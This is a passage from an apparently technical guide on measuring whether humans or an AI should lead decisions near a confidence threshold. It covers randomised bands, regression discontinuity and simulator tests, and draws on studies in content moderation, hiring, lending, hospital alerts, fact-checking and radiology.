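The figures assume that humans and the AI are equally good at the threshold, humans are 2 points better at the bottom of a 20% band, and the AI is 2 points better at the top, so β₃ is 0.05. Doubling the width of the band quadruples the extra errors, because who leads matters more in the added cases.

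In principle, an organisation could choose the D that best balances the two. If λ is the value it places on precision, the best D is √(1 − β₃/λ), or zero if β₃ is larger than λ. Owen and Varian admit that λ is hard to choose and that β₃ may be largely unknown before the experiment. They suggest picking the smallest band that gives a set fraction of a full randomised trial's precision. A D of about 0.43 gives half the precision and causes 18% as many extra errors as the full trial.

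Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) study a similar trade-off in hiring, where firms can select from groups with a proven record or try under-represented groups to learn about their quality. They built a résumé-screening algorithm that gives weight to learning. Such methods adjust their choices as results arrive, so they suit posts that the platform can grade within days better than scans whose outcomes come from a cancer registry two years later.

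Owen and Varian prove that, when each party leads half the cases overall, any sliding scale that is symmetrical about the threshold has the same loss and precision as some coin-toss band. By their formula, drawing a threshold for each case from a range covering 20% of the posts is equivalent to tossing a coin for about 12% of them. It therefore randomises less, and gives less information, than tossing a coin for the full 20%.

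Thresholds are often far from the middle of the scores. Owen and Varian consider a treatment that only 15% of people can have. Treating the top 10% and randomising the next 10% is 1.62 times as efficient at estimating how the effect changes with the score as treating everyone above the 85th percentile. A central band of the same size would be only 1.06 times as efficient as a central threshold. However, off-centre designs are imprecise to begin with, and even with its band, this one has more than 11 times the variance of a fixed threshold in the middle.

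In the earlier 1,000-case example, the AI led 80% of the cases. By the same formulas, randomising who leads the cases between the 10th and 30th percentiles would make that estimate about 2.3 times as efficient.

### Valuing every threshold in the band

The platform can use the same posts to estimate the value of any threshold inside the band, including thresholds it never used. The method is inverse-probability weighting. For a threshold t, the estimate is

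V̂(t) = (1/N) × Σ w(t) × T,

where the sum runs over all posts and T is 1 for a correct decision. Let p be the logged probability that the AI would lead the post. The weight w(t) is 1/p if the AI led the post and would also have led it under t. It is 1/(1 − p) if a human led the post and would also have led it under t. If t would have given the post to the other party, the weight is zero.

With a fair coin, every matching post in the band therefore counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar post that went to the other party. Posts outside the band count once. Suppose a month in the band produces these results.

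| Part of the band | AI-led posts | AI errors | Human-led posts | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 500 | 40 | 500 | 20 |
| Upper half | 500 | 20 | 500 | 20 |

A threshold at the bottom of the band would have the AI lead all 2,000 posts and produce an estimated 2 × (40 + 20) = 120 errors. The current threshold, in the middle, would produce 2 × (20 + 20) = 80. A threshold at the top would also produce 80, but moderators would have to lead another 1,000 posts, so the platform should leave the threshold where it is. Across the whole band, the AI made errors on 6% of its posts and humans on 4%. A manager who looked only at those averages might have given the entire band to the moderators and gained nothing from the extra work. (Like the formula for V(t), these estimates assume no interference, which only the shift-by-shift version can check.)

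The weights cause more trouble when the software draws a threshold for each case. Near the bottom of the band, the AI might have a 2% chance of leading, and any post it led would count as 50. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* mentions a rule of thumb, which is to leave out cases where that probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a more careful approach, which drops the cases with the largest weights and adds a range for what they could have contributed. If that range is wide, the experiment needs to try the rarely used thresholds more often, whereas a large sampling error only requires more cases.

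The same paper reports a large test of the method on the search engine Bing, which used thresholds to decide which adverts appeared prominently and which went to the sidebar. For each page view, the engine multiplied these thresholds by a random number that averaged 1 and usually fell between 0.52 and 1.74. After five weeks and 22 million pages, the researchers reweighted the results to estimate what other thresholds would have produced. Their estimates for thresholds about 18% lower closely matched the results from a separate group of pages that used those lower thresholds. The estimates became much less certain for thresholds outside the range tested. Randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent adverts compared with pages that had none, but it had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

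No human led any of those decisions, and Bing could collect far more data than a clinic or a moderation team. But the test shows that reweighting data collected under a randomly varied threshold can accurately predict the effect of using another threshold live.

### How long the platform has to wait

A coin toss gives each party about 1,000 posts from the band each month. To compare error rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power and a 5% test, the platform needs about

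7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

posts per party. Detecting 6% against 4% takes about 1,860 posts each, which is just under two months' work. That is for the average over the whole band. To detect the same difference separately in each quarter of the band, the platform would need more than seven months.

The expected number of extra errors is the number of posts that change leader times the difference in error rates between the new leader and the old one. In the lower half of the example's band, the coin moves 500 posts a month from humans to the AI, whose error rate there is 4 points higher, so it adds 20 errors. In the upper half, it moves 500 posts a month from the AI to humans, which adds no errors because the two are equally accurate there. The band therefore has 100 errors a month, compared with 80 under the current rule, or about 37 extra errors over the whole experiment.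 If the AI had previously led the whole band, the experiment would have prevented 20 errors a month.

Nobody knows these error rates beforehand, so the platform should work out the cost for the largest difference it considers plausible before it starts.

A band of this size can measure ordinary errors, but the platform needs other evidence about rare and serious ones. If the AI leaves up a credible threat of violence in 0.2% of posts in the band and humans do so in 0.1%, detecting the difference takes about 23,500 posts per party, or about two years. By then, the platform will probably have replaced the AI. If the difference is the same throughout the band, randomising around the current threshold adds no expected harm, because it moves as many posts from the AI to humans as from humans to the AI. If humans had led the whole band before, the experiment would leave up about one extra threat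 a month, or roughly 24 over the two years.

### Experiments in hiring and lending

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, describes an experiment in which an algorithm overrode some decisions by human screeners at a large company hiring software engineers. The algorithm estimated the chance that each of about 40,000 applicants would receive a job offer. Only the 800 or so with a chance of at least 10% were eligible, a cut-off that partly reflected how many extra interviews the company could manage. A random half of them automatically got an interview, and human screeners decided on the other half and on everyone below the cut-off. The experiment therefore randomised everyone above a threshold rather than a band around it.

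Screeners interviewed about 50% of applicants in the human-led half. The interview rate was 30 percentage points higher in the AI-led half, and about 20% of applicants in each half had withdrawn. Cowgill divided the extra passes by the extra interviews to find the pass rate among applicants whom only the algorithm would have interviewed, which was 37%. For 400 AI-led applicants, that means about 120 more interviews and 44 more job offers than under human-led screening.

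Cowgill reports that these applicants were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. Those who joined the company were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, judged by lines of code added and deleted. Lines of code are a crude measure, although colleagues had to review each contribution. The draft still has placeholders for some of the comparison figures, so the exact sizes of these advantages are somewhat uncertain.

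The experiment's best feature is that interviewers and applicants didn't know it was happening, and the personnel database made each automatic interview look like a human screener's choice. Screeners who didn't know the algorithm's choice agreed with it on 60% of the eligible applicants who hadn't withdrawn. When Cowgill told screeners that the algorithm had recommended an interview, they agreed on 85%. The algorithm could only add interviews, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the company let it reject people.

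A car lender in the United States randomised across the whole range of scores, sending about 2 million loan applications to either an automated system or human underwriters with equal chances (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021, *Rise of the Machines*). In the version published in 2025, Jansen and colleagues found that the automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did much worse on the riskier and more complex ones. Handing the hard cases to humans would have been a mistake here, and randomising only within a narrow band of low-risk applications wouldn't have revealed it.

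However, only about 140,000 applications, or 7% of those randomised, became loans whose repayment the lender could observe. The automated system also charged higher interest rates. The two groups of borrowers may therefore have differed, which could explain part of the gap in defaults.

Neither company used a band around a working threshold. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* mentions other uses of such designs only in areas such as scholarships, drug rehabilitation and child abuse prevention. Live randomised bands between humans and AI therefore look uncommon in published research, although companies may run them without publishing the results.

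### Objections to randomising

Palomba and colleagues gave no reasons for calling chance-based handovers impractical. They are probably right if they meant that most existing systems use fixed rules, but the lender's 2 million applications are strong evidence that organisations can randomise. Adding a random draw to the software that routes cases is easier than getting permission for it or having staff available for whichever cases the draw gives them. A coin-toss band centred on the threshold at least leaves the moderators' average workload unchanged.

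The ethical objection is more serious, because some people will get a worse decision because of the draw. The usual defence is that nobody knows which leader is better near the threshold. Scores are also imprecise, so a post at 0.79 may differ from one at 0.81 only by noise. A fixed threshold treats the two differently too, but without producing a fair comparison. Owen and Varian give the example of the Lanarkshire milk experiment, which tested whether daily milk improved schoolchildren's health. Some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most. That may have been the best use of the milk, but it badly damaged the experiment, and they suggest that a tie-breaker design might have been a good compromise.

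This defence fails where there is already good evidence that one leader is safer. If a clinic knows that its AI misses cancers in a certain kind of scan, it can't claim to be uncertain about those scans, so it should exclude them even if their scores are in the band. Randomising is also harder to defend when the stakes are higher. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* describes randomising perks such as service upgrades as less of an ethical problem than withholding a treatment from the people who most deserve it, and missed cancers are closer to the second case.

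A clinic can avoid much of the problem by randomising only above the threshold, where the AI currently leads. The draw can then switch a patient from the AI to a radiologist, but never the reverse. The clinic loses little evidence this way if it can run the AI silently on the scans below the threshold and grade its answers against a later diagnosis. Silent grading doesn't work for loans or bail, because of selective labels. Patients could still be harmed if the radiologists turned out to be worse than the AI on scans above the threshold, for example by ordering unnecessary biopsies, but they would get the same care as before the clinic adopted the AI.

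A band also gives no direct evidence about scores outside it, so the analyst would have to extrapolate there, as with past records. As a partial remedy, Owen and Varian mention giving the less usual leader a small probability ε of leading outside the band. With ε at 1%, about 80 of the platform's 8,000 other posts would change leader each month, 40 on each side. That is too few to detect a 2-point difference within a year, but enough to show fairly quickly if a leader gets a fifth of the posts wrong. Alternatively, if the results favour a threshold near one end of the band, the platform can centre the next band there.

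### What randomisation leaves unsolved

When the groups are compared as assigned, randomisation within the band removes confounding by anything that was true of a case before the draw, including things nobody recorded, such as a smudge on a scan or a slur that the AI missed. The groups can still differ by chance, but the statistical test allows for that. Factors other than confounding can still affect what a difference between the groups means.

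Overrides shrink the measured difference between human-led and AI-led posts. If humans are 2 points better throughout the band and moderators take back a random 10% of the posts assigned to the AI, the difference falls to 1.8 points and the platform needs about 2,250 posts per party instead of 1,860. The 1.8 points are still a fair estimate of the policy's effect with overrides allowed. To estimate the effect on the posts that the AI kept, the analyst can use Cowgill's method and divide 1.8 by the 90% of posts whose leader the draw changed, which gives 2 points. This assumes that the assignment affected the outcome only by changing who led. The assumption would fail if, for example, moderators spent so long watching the AI's posts that they rushed their own, which is also a form of interference.

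Staff may behave differently if they know about the experiment. A moderator who sees that a post belongs to the trial might take extra care, and one who sees that the AI was nearly confident enough to lead might just agree with it. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to a worse combined result. In Cowgill's study, agreement rose from 60% to 85% when people learned the AI's choice, which shows how much that knowledge can change the human arm.

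If moderators are meant to review the human-led posts without AI advice, their screens should hide the AI's output and score, and posts in the band should look like any others in the queue. The platform can do this without false database entries, and it can tell moderators that a trial is under way without telling them which posts are in it.

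## Learning from a fixed threshold when randomisation is refused

An ethics committee may turn down a randomised band, or an organisation may have a contract with customers that requires a human to review every post below a certain score. The organisation must then use a fixed threshold, but it can still learn from the cases closest to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a post that scores 0.801 is hardly different from one that scores 0.799, but the AI leads the first and a moderator leads the second. Regression discontinuity compares outcomes just above and just below the threshold to estimate whether the AI or the moderator does better on posts like these.

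### Estimating the gap at the threshold

Suppose the moderation platform fixes its threshold at 0.80 and studies the 2,000 posts a month that score between 0.70 and 0.90. Moderators lead on the 1,000 posts below the threshold and get 4% wrong at every score. The AI leads on the 1,000 above it, and its error rate falls steadily from 6% at 0.80 to 2% at 0.90. At the threshold, where the posts are the same, the moderators' error rate is 2 percentage points lower than the AI's, even though both average 4% across the posts they lead on.

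In the earlier notation, h(t) and a(t) are the accuracy of humans and of the AI at the threshold, and regression discontinuity estimates the difference as

h(t) − a(t) = lim(s↑t) E[T | S = s] − lim(s↓t) E[T | S = s].

The first limit is the accuracy that moderators approach as scores rise towards the threshold, and the second is the accuracy that the AI approaches as scores fall towards it. The equation relies on the continuity assumption that neither h(s) nor a(s) jumps at t. Nobody can check this directly, because moderators never lead a post scored 0.801 and the AI never leads one scored 0.799.

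To estimate the limits, the analyst chooses a bandwidth b, keeps the posts that score within b of the threshold, and fits a separate line on each side. Posts nearer the threshold usually get more weight, often the triangular weight 1 − |S − t|/b, which falls to zero at distance b. The estimate is the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

A wide bandwidth uses more posts, but straight lines may not fit over the whole range. Halving the bandwidth makes straight lines more plausible, but also halves the number of posts and makes the confidence interval about 40% wider. Standard software estimates the error from poorly fitting lines and the error from having few posts, then picks the bandwidth that minimises the total. Analysts then try other bandwidths to check whether the result changes.

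The estimate is imprecise even when the lines are straight, because a fitted line is least certain at its ends and the threshold is at the end of both. With all 2,000 posts equally weighted, the 95% interval after a month would extend about 3.6 points either side of the estimate. Detecting the 2-point gap with 80% power would take nearly seven months, whereas detecting a 2-point average difference across the band with a coin toss would take just under two.

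The result applies only to posts that score 0.80, so it shows which way to move the threshold but not how far. In this example, the advantage would be gone by 0.85, but the platform would have to move the threshold and repeat the analysis to learn that.

If moderators take some posts back from the AI, crossing the threshold changes who leads on only some of the posts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions a "fuzzy" version of the method for thresholds that influence decisions without fully determining them. The analyst divides the jump in accuracy at the threshold by the jump in the share of posts that humans lead, as with overrides in a randomised band.

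### Warning signs near the threshold

The comparison fails if people can choose which side of the threshold a case falls on. A radiographer who distrusts the AI might retake a borderline scan until its score sends it to a radiologist. The radiographer would retake the scans that looked worrying, so the human-led side would contain more cancers than the AI-led side, even right at the threshold.

One sign of this is bunching, an unusual number of cases just to one side of the threshold. If the platform's posts are spread evenly across scores, about 100 a month should fall in each 0.01 interval. Finding 60 just below the threshold and 140 just above it would be very unlikely by chance, and might mean that users had learned to reword posts until the AI took them. Formal tests estimate the density of scores on each side of the threshold and compare the two. They can miss a small jump, and they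 cannot detect manipulation if people move equal numbers of cases in both directions.

As a second check, the analyst therefore runs the same regression with an outcome that the choice of leader can't have affected, such as a patient's age or the length of a post. A jump at the threshold suggests that the two sides contain different kinds of cases. The analyst can also run the original regression at false thresholds, such as 0.75 and 0.85, where the leader doesn't change. A jump there suggests that accuracy changes too abruptly for the method.

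These checks may all miss another rule that takes effect at the same score. Suppose the score that sends a scan to a radiologist also triggers an extra follow-up visit for the patient. The analyst would then credit the radiologist with the effect of the visit. To rule this out, the clinic needs a list of everything that happens at that score. If the other rule is older than the handover policy, the analyst can also look for a jump at that score in records from before the policy began.

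### When the AI's answers exist for every case

An organisation that can run the AI on the cases humans led may not need regression discontinuity. Palomba and colleagues show that the analyst can then calculate the average effect of handing cases over, for all human-led cases or any group of them, without assuming continuity.

In the 1,000-case example, the average effect over the 200 hard cases is 15 points. Developers more often report the accuracy of the whole system minus that of the AI alone, which here is 93.8% − 90.8%, or 3 points. Palomba and colleagues prove that this difference equals the effect on the handed-over cases times the share of cases handed over (15 × 0.2), so it can look unimpressive just because humans lead few cases.

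If each case has only one party's decision, the analyst can estimate the effect only at the threshold. Cases have only one decision when running the AI again is expensive, has side effects or would expose confidential data. The same is true whenever the analyst is asking about cases that the AI led, for example to decide whether moderators should take more posts.

Palomba and colleagues tried both approaches on one synthetic and four real datasets, using seven systems for deciding which cases to hand over, each at a range of thresholds. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.000075.

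The direct comparison gave clear results on most of the data. When the best hate-speech system kept 90% of the posts, humans were 29.5 points more accurate than the AI on the other 10%. On chest X-rays, the largest gain for the best system was 20.9 points. That gain was significant for men but smaller and not significant for women, so Palomba and colleagues conclude that only the men benefited. But the test set had fewer than 900 X-rays, and the estimate for women is too uncertain to be more than weak evidence that they gained nothing.

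Regression discontinuity worked well on the synthetic data, which had 10,000 test cases and large differences between humans and the AI. For the best system, humans were 35.6 points worse than the AI at the threshold when the AI kept 20% of cases, and 48.5 points better when it kept 60%. The estimate changed sign between 40% and 50%, where the system's overall accuracy peaked. This matches the theory, since neither humans nor the AI should have an advantage at the most accurate threshold.

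Most of the estimates on the real datasets were not significant. An exception was the same hate-speech system, again keeping 90% of posts, where humans were 34.8 points better at the threshold. Judging by the reported p-values, the standard error was roughly three times that of the direct comparison.

The galaxy image data failed the checks. Palomba and colleagues found significant jumps at false thresholds, and most of their density tests rejected a smooth spread of scores. The scores clustered around one value, so a tiny change in score could mean a large change in accuracy. An organisation with one decision per case would have had only this doubtful estimate.

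### A hospital alert at a score of 65

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, applied the method at Stanford Hospital. They studied the Epic Deterioration Index, which uses 31 clinical measures to score a patient's risk of becoming dangerously ill from 0 to 100, and updates the score every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and physician received an alert instructing them to meet and work through a checklist. Clinicians led care on both sides of the threshold, so the study compares human-led care with and without an AI alert, rather than humans with AI.

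Between January 2021 and November 2022, 9,938 patients stayed on the wards that used the alert. Gallo and colleagues' main analysis used the 963 patients whose highest score before any emergency was within 7 points of the threshold of 65. The outcome was an escalation, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest. At the threshold, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in escalations (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1).

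Scores showed no sign of bunching at 65, and there was no significant jump there in age, other illnesses or how far into the stay the highest score came. Gallo and colleagues also analysed patients whose scores no clinician had seen, from before the alert began and from wards that didn't have it. Among these patients, escalations were 2.7 points higher just above 65 than just below it, with an interval from 3.7 points lower to 9.1 points higher. An older rule at the same score is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of 10 points.

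The result was more fragile in other ways. The software selected a bandwidth of 6.09, but Gallo and colleagues used 7 because an outlier below the threshold seemed to have distorted the software's selection. They estimated a fall at every bandwidth they tried, though beyond 9 points the interval included zero. Neither intensive-care transfers nor the other escalations fell significantly when analysed separately. Adding deaths to the outcome reduced the estimated fall to 7.0 points, which was also not significant.

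The main estimate used 963 patients, fewer than one in ten, and was less precise than that number suggests. With triangular weights and evenly spread scores, the value of a fitted line at the threshold has 4.8 times the variance of a plain average of the same patients' outcomes. The study therefore had roughly the precision of a randomised trial with 200 patients.

The study's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 4.9 points, so an estimate had to be at least about 9.6 points to be statistically significant. If the true fall was 5 points, the study had only about a 17% chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate would have been almost twice the true fall or more. A hospital planning to copy the alert should probably expect a fall of less than 10.4 points. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many patients, or nearly 40,000 admissions.

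The estimate is also for the combined effect of the score, alert, meeting and checklist. Much of the benefit at Stanford may have come from getting the nurse and physician to meet, in which case a simpler score might have worked as well. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared scores across 362,926 hospital encounters and found that the Epic index predicted deterioration less well than NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate by hand.

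### Scores that respond to the alert

Using the highest score creates another problem because an alert can change later scores. Suppose a patient scores 65 in the morning and, without treatment, would reach 80 by evening. If the alert leads to treatment that keeps the score from rising above 65, the highest score stays at 65 and the patient counts as borderline. A similar patient who scores 64 gets no alert, reaches 80 and drops out of the comparison. The group just above the threshold therefore contains some very sick patients with no counterparts just below it.

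Gallo and colleagues recognised this risk and expected it to make the alert look less effective than it was. They also found that patients near the threshold reached their highest score at about the time they first crossed 65. This finding is only partly reassuring, because the same pattern would appear if the alert had kept later scores down.

*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) calculates the bias for a model in which each patient has two scores. In one example, a true 4-point fall in risk appears as a 1-point rise. If alerts can only lower later scores, any bias comes with bunching, and the amount of bunching limits how large the bias can be. But an alert might lower some patients' scores through treatment and raise others' because staff take more measurements. These effects can cancel out in the patient counts, so that no bunching appears,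 and still leave a bias that a narrower bandwidth won't remove.

Hait suggests that such studies repeat the analysis with a score recorded before any alert, such as the first score, but does not reassess the Stanford result. This problem would affect a customer-service conversation that the AI rescores after every message, but not a mammogram that it scores once.

### When the threshold or the model changes

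The AI or its threshold may change over seven months. If the platform raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 halfway through, the AI leads posts scoring 0.82 in the first half and moderators lead them in the second, so the pooled data have no single threshold. A new version of the model may also give the same score to different kinds of post than the old version did. If the updates use earlier results, the treatment of one case affects the scores of later ones, which breaks the usual assumption of no interference between cases.

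*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by calculating counterfactual risk scores, which are the scores each patient would have had under every version of the model and threshold used so far. Each score is measured as a distance from the threshold in force at the time. If a clinic refers patients above a 10% risk and later raises the threshold to 15%, a patient with a 12% risk is 2 points above the first threshold and 3 points below the second. The clinic would refer that patient before the change but not after it, so researchers can compare two patients with this pair of scores when only one was referred.

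The analyst first rescores every patient with each version of the scoring model and reduces each patient's scores to a few numbers, which works because successive versions are usually similar. The analyst then fits a model of the outcome for treated and untreated patients and uses it to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. The estimate is the average difference between these two predictions among patients whose score under the current version is close to the current threshold.

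Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method in five simulations of heart-disease prevention, reporting results for 3,000 patients in each. In the first, the threshold rose from 10% to about 18% so that the programme would receive 30% of patients. They estimated that a referral raised the probability of attending a preventive visit by 0.240 (interval 0.193 to 0.288). The true increase was 0.247.

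The method was less accurate when the model changed. It estimated 0.132 after the model was recalibrated and 0.128 after race and gender were removed from it, while the true value was 0.090 in both cases. Both intervals included the true value, but they were wide. Over 2,000 repetitions, the method had less bias and less total error than four alternatives, though none of them was an ordinary regression discontinuity.

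To use this method, an organisation has to keep every version of the model and the inputs for every case. The method also assumes that early and late cases come from the same population, which is more plausible for heart patients over a year than for a platform whose users keep inventing new slurs. It does not account for interference through workload.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues recommend waiting before the first update, then making small, infrequent changes. If an organisation can't do that, it can analyse each version separately, though each analysis will have fewer cases. If only the threshold has changed, Palomba and colleagues point to methods that combine data from two thresholds to estimate the effect at the scores between them. These methods require the same AI and similar human experts in both periods, and they assume that results under the two thresholds would otherwise have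 followed parallel trends.

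## Running a simulator A/B test with human participants

A platform that has always kept its threshold at 0.80 has no live results for 0.95, and it may not want to get them by experimenting on real threats of violence. A simulator A/B test lets it try the new threshold on stored posts instead.

### Building the test

The participants should be the people who would work under the policy. For a moderation policy, that means moderators, ideally from every shift and level of experience. Volunteers from the internet are cheaper and will find faults in the interface, but they may respond to the AI differently from professionals.

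The platform picks stored posts, and experts decide the right answer for each without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. Participants need to judge only the posts that a policy sends to humans, because the platform can look up what the AI decided on the rest. Their screens, written guidance and time limits should match the ones used at work.

A random sample of posts would contain few hard ones. It is safer to get enough of them by using more cases, in a mix close to the live one, than by adding extra hard posts and weighting the results afterwards. Weighting can correct for the changed proportions. In the 1,000-case example, humans get 98% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones right, so their accuracy in a simulator with equal numbers of each would be 91.5%. Weighting the two results by their live shares (80% and 20%) would bring it back to 95.4%. But weighting can't correct for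 changes in people's behaviour caused by an unusual mix, like those seen when radiologists reread the cancer-heavy set of mammograms.

The AI's mistakes raise the same problem. If its advice is wrong on one post in four in the simulator but one in 25 at work, participants will learn to check it more carefully than they normally would. At a realistic error rate, though, few participants will see the worst failures. If the AI misses a credible threat once in 500 posts, a participant who judges 100 posts has about an 18% chance of seeing it happen.

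One solution is to stage a single dangerous failure for each participant after a long run of sound advice, similar to Anthropic's test with one dangerous command per tester. Each participant then provides only one result, caught or missed, so the test needs many people. By the sample-size formula used for the randomised band, distinguishing a 30% catch rate from a 20% one takes about 290 participants per policy.

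The platform can give each participant one randomly chosen policy, or give everyone each policy in turn. Taking turns needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. If participants' true accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each judges 40 posts, a test with one policy per person needs about 2.7 times as many participants as one where everybody judges 20 posts under each of two policies. (This assumes that a change of policy affects everyone's accuracy by about the same amount.)

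When each participant works under both policies, habits can carry over from the first to the second. A moderator who has spent an hour with very reliable advice may keep trusting the advice after the policy changes. Having half the participants start with each policy keeps practice and tiredness from favouring one policy, but it doesn't fully solve the problem if one policy leaves stronger habits than the other. The analyst should therefore also compare participants on only the first policy they worked under, where nothing can have carried over. If the platform wants to study trust that builds up over weeks, it should give each person a single policy throughout.

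### Predicting policies that nobody has tried

Even in a simulator, nobody can test every combination of threshold and display. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people respond to AI advice at each level of confidence, then used the results to predict the accuracy of policies they hadn't tried.

Lay people recruited through Prolific, an online research panel, fact-checked statements written from Wikipedia, judging each one true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in mid-2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 0.7 were true.

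In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing x, the AI's probability that the statement was true. When the AI decides alone, it answers "true" if x is above 0.5 and "false" if x is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At x = 0.5, the AI is right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than they would have done by copying the AI.

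The predicted accuracy of any policy is then

E[1{AI leads} × max(x, 1 − x) + 1{human leads} × q(x′)],

where x′ is the probability that the person can work out from whatever the policy shows them. For example, 65.4% of all the statements were true, and participants knew this. Someone who gets no AI advice should therefore do as well as someone who sees an AI probability of 0.654, which gives a prediction of 67.3%.

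This assumes that only the probability matters. People who know that a statement comes from a group in which 70% are true must do as well as people who see that the AI gives that particular statement a 70% chance of being true. The assumption fails if statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people, because a mixed group then contains some easy statements that people would get right without help.

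How much the AI should reveal depends on the shape of q, the curve relating people's accuracy to the AI probability they are shown. People were right about 73% of the time when shown 0.24 and 79% when shown 0.81. If a policy sends them equal numbers of these cases and shows each case's probability, they average 76%. If it shows only the group's average, 0.525, they should get about 63% right. But the curve is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so showing exact probabilities adds very little for cases in that range.

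According to these calculations, the best policy is for the AI to lead when x is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and for people to lead otherwise, with the AI's probability shown on screen. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies in random order.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads confident cases; humans lead the rest with AI advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |
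| AI leads confident cases; humans lead the rest without AI advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Humans lead every case with the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Humans lead every case with one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Humans lead every case without AI advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases between the participants and the AI was therefore better than giving them all to one or the other. The policy with the highest predicted accuracy also had the highest measured accuracy.

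Its lead over the second policy was only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. If AI-led statements are counted as taking no human time, people spent about 20 seconds per statement under the first policy and 16 under the second, partly because the second leaves them fewer statements. An organisation that pays for human time would probably be better off without the advice.

The method was less accurate at predicting how much AI advice helps when humans lead every case. It predicted a gain of 6.2 points, but the measured gain was 3.5. One reason is that people without advice did better than expected, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for them. Another is that people who saw the AI's exact probability got 73.5% right in the first stage but only 72.3% in the second, which took place two months later with the same policy and task.

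Still, the method did better than assuming that people perform equally well with and without advice. Predictions based on people's unaided results would have been 61% accuracy when the three-signal display showed its lowest probability and 74% when it showed its highest. Agarwal and colleagues predicted 73% and 79%, and the measured figures were 73% and 78%. The value of a threshold therefore depends on whether people get AI advice in the human-led cases.

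They also used q to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. Sol alone, with web search, gets 86.4% of the statements right. The best policy would give people 13.9% of statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would beat Sol alone by only about 0.4 points. No participants worked with Sol, so the prediction assumes that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

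The answer key is also unreliable at this level of accuracy. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels. If those 20 are typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and a predicted gain of 0.4 points is too small to trust.

### Radiologists with and without advice

Professionals responded differently in an earlier experiment. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI gave a probability for each possible abnormality. Radiologists read the X-rays with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

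The researchers used three versions of the test to deal with order and memory:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each condition, with the conditions in random order.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

The second version compares the same radiologist on the same patient with and without advice, which gives precise estimates if the radiologist has forgotten the earlier reading. The gap between sessions seems to have been long enough, because the AI's predictions pulled radiologists' answers towards them in the session where they appeared but not in later ones. In the third version, the AI's prediction can't influence the unaided reading because radiologists see it only afterwards, but this design can't separate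 the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look.

Five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital provided the reference standard. The AI alone was better than 78% of the participating radiologists at telling abnormal cases from normal ones, judged by that standard. Its advice narrowed the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy and made them about 4% slower. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the reference standard.

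The AI's advice had no effect on average because its gains and losses cancelled out. It helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. From these results, the researchers calculated that the best policy would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI advice, and few to a radiologist with advice.

Both experiments imply that the AI should lead many of the cases it is confident about, but they differ on what to show the humans who lead the rest. Uncertain advice made little difference to the fact-checkers but made the radiologists less accurate. The fact-checkers gave the AI roughly the right weight but were too sure of their own information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that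 professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. A platform that tested its policy on lay volunteers could therefore train its moderators to correct the wrong mistake.

Unlike the fact-checking policies, the radiologists' policy never went through a second stage with new participants. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since proposed a variation, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, in which the AI would read the cases it is confident about and clinicians would read the others, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This would require finding out whether a clinician is unsure before showing the advice. Asking for an opinion first may change how the clinician thinks about the case, so this policy needs its own test.

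### AI first or doctor first

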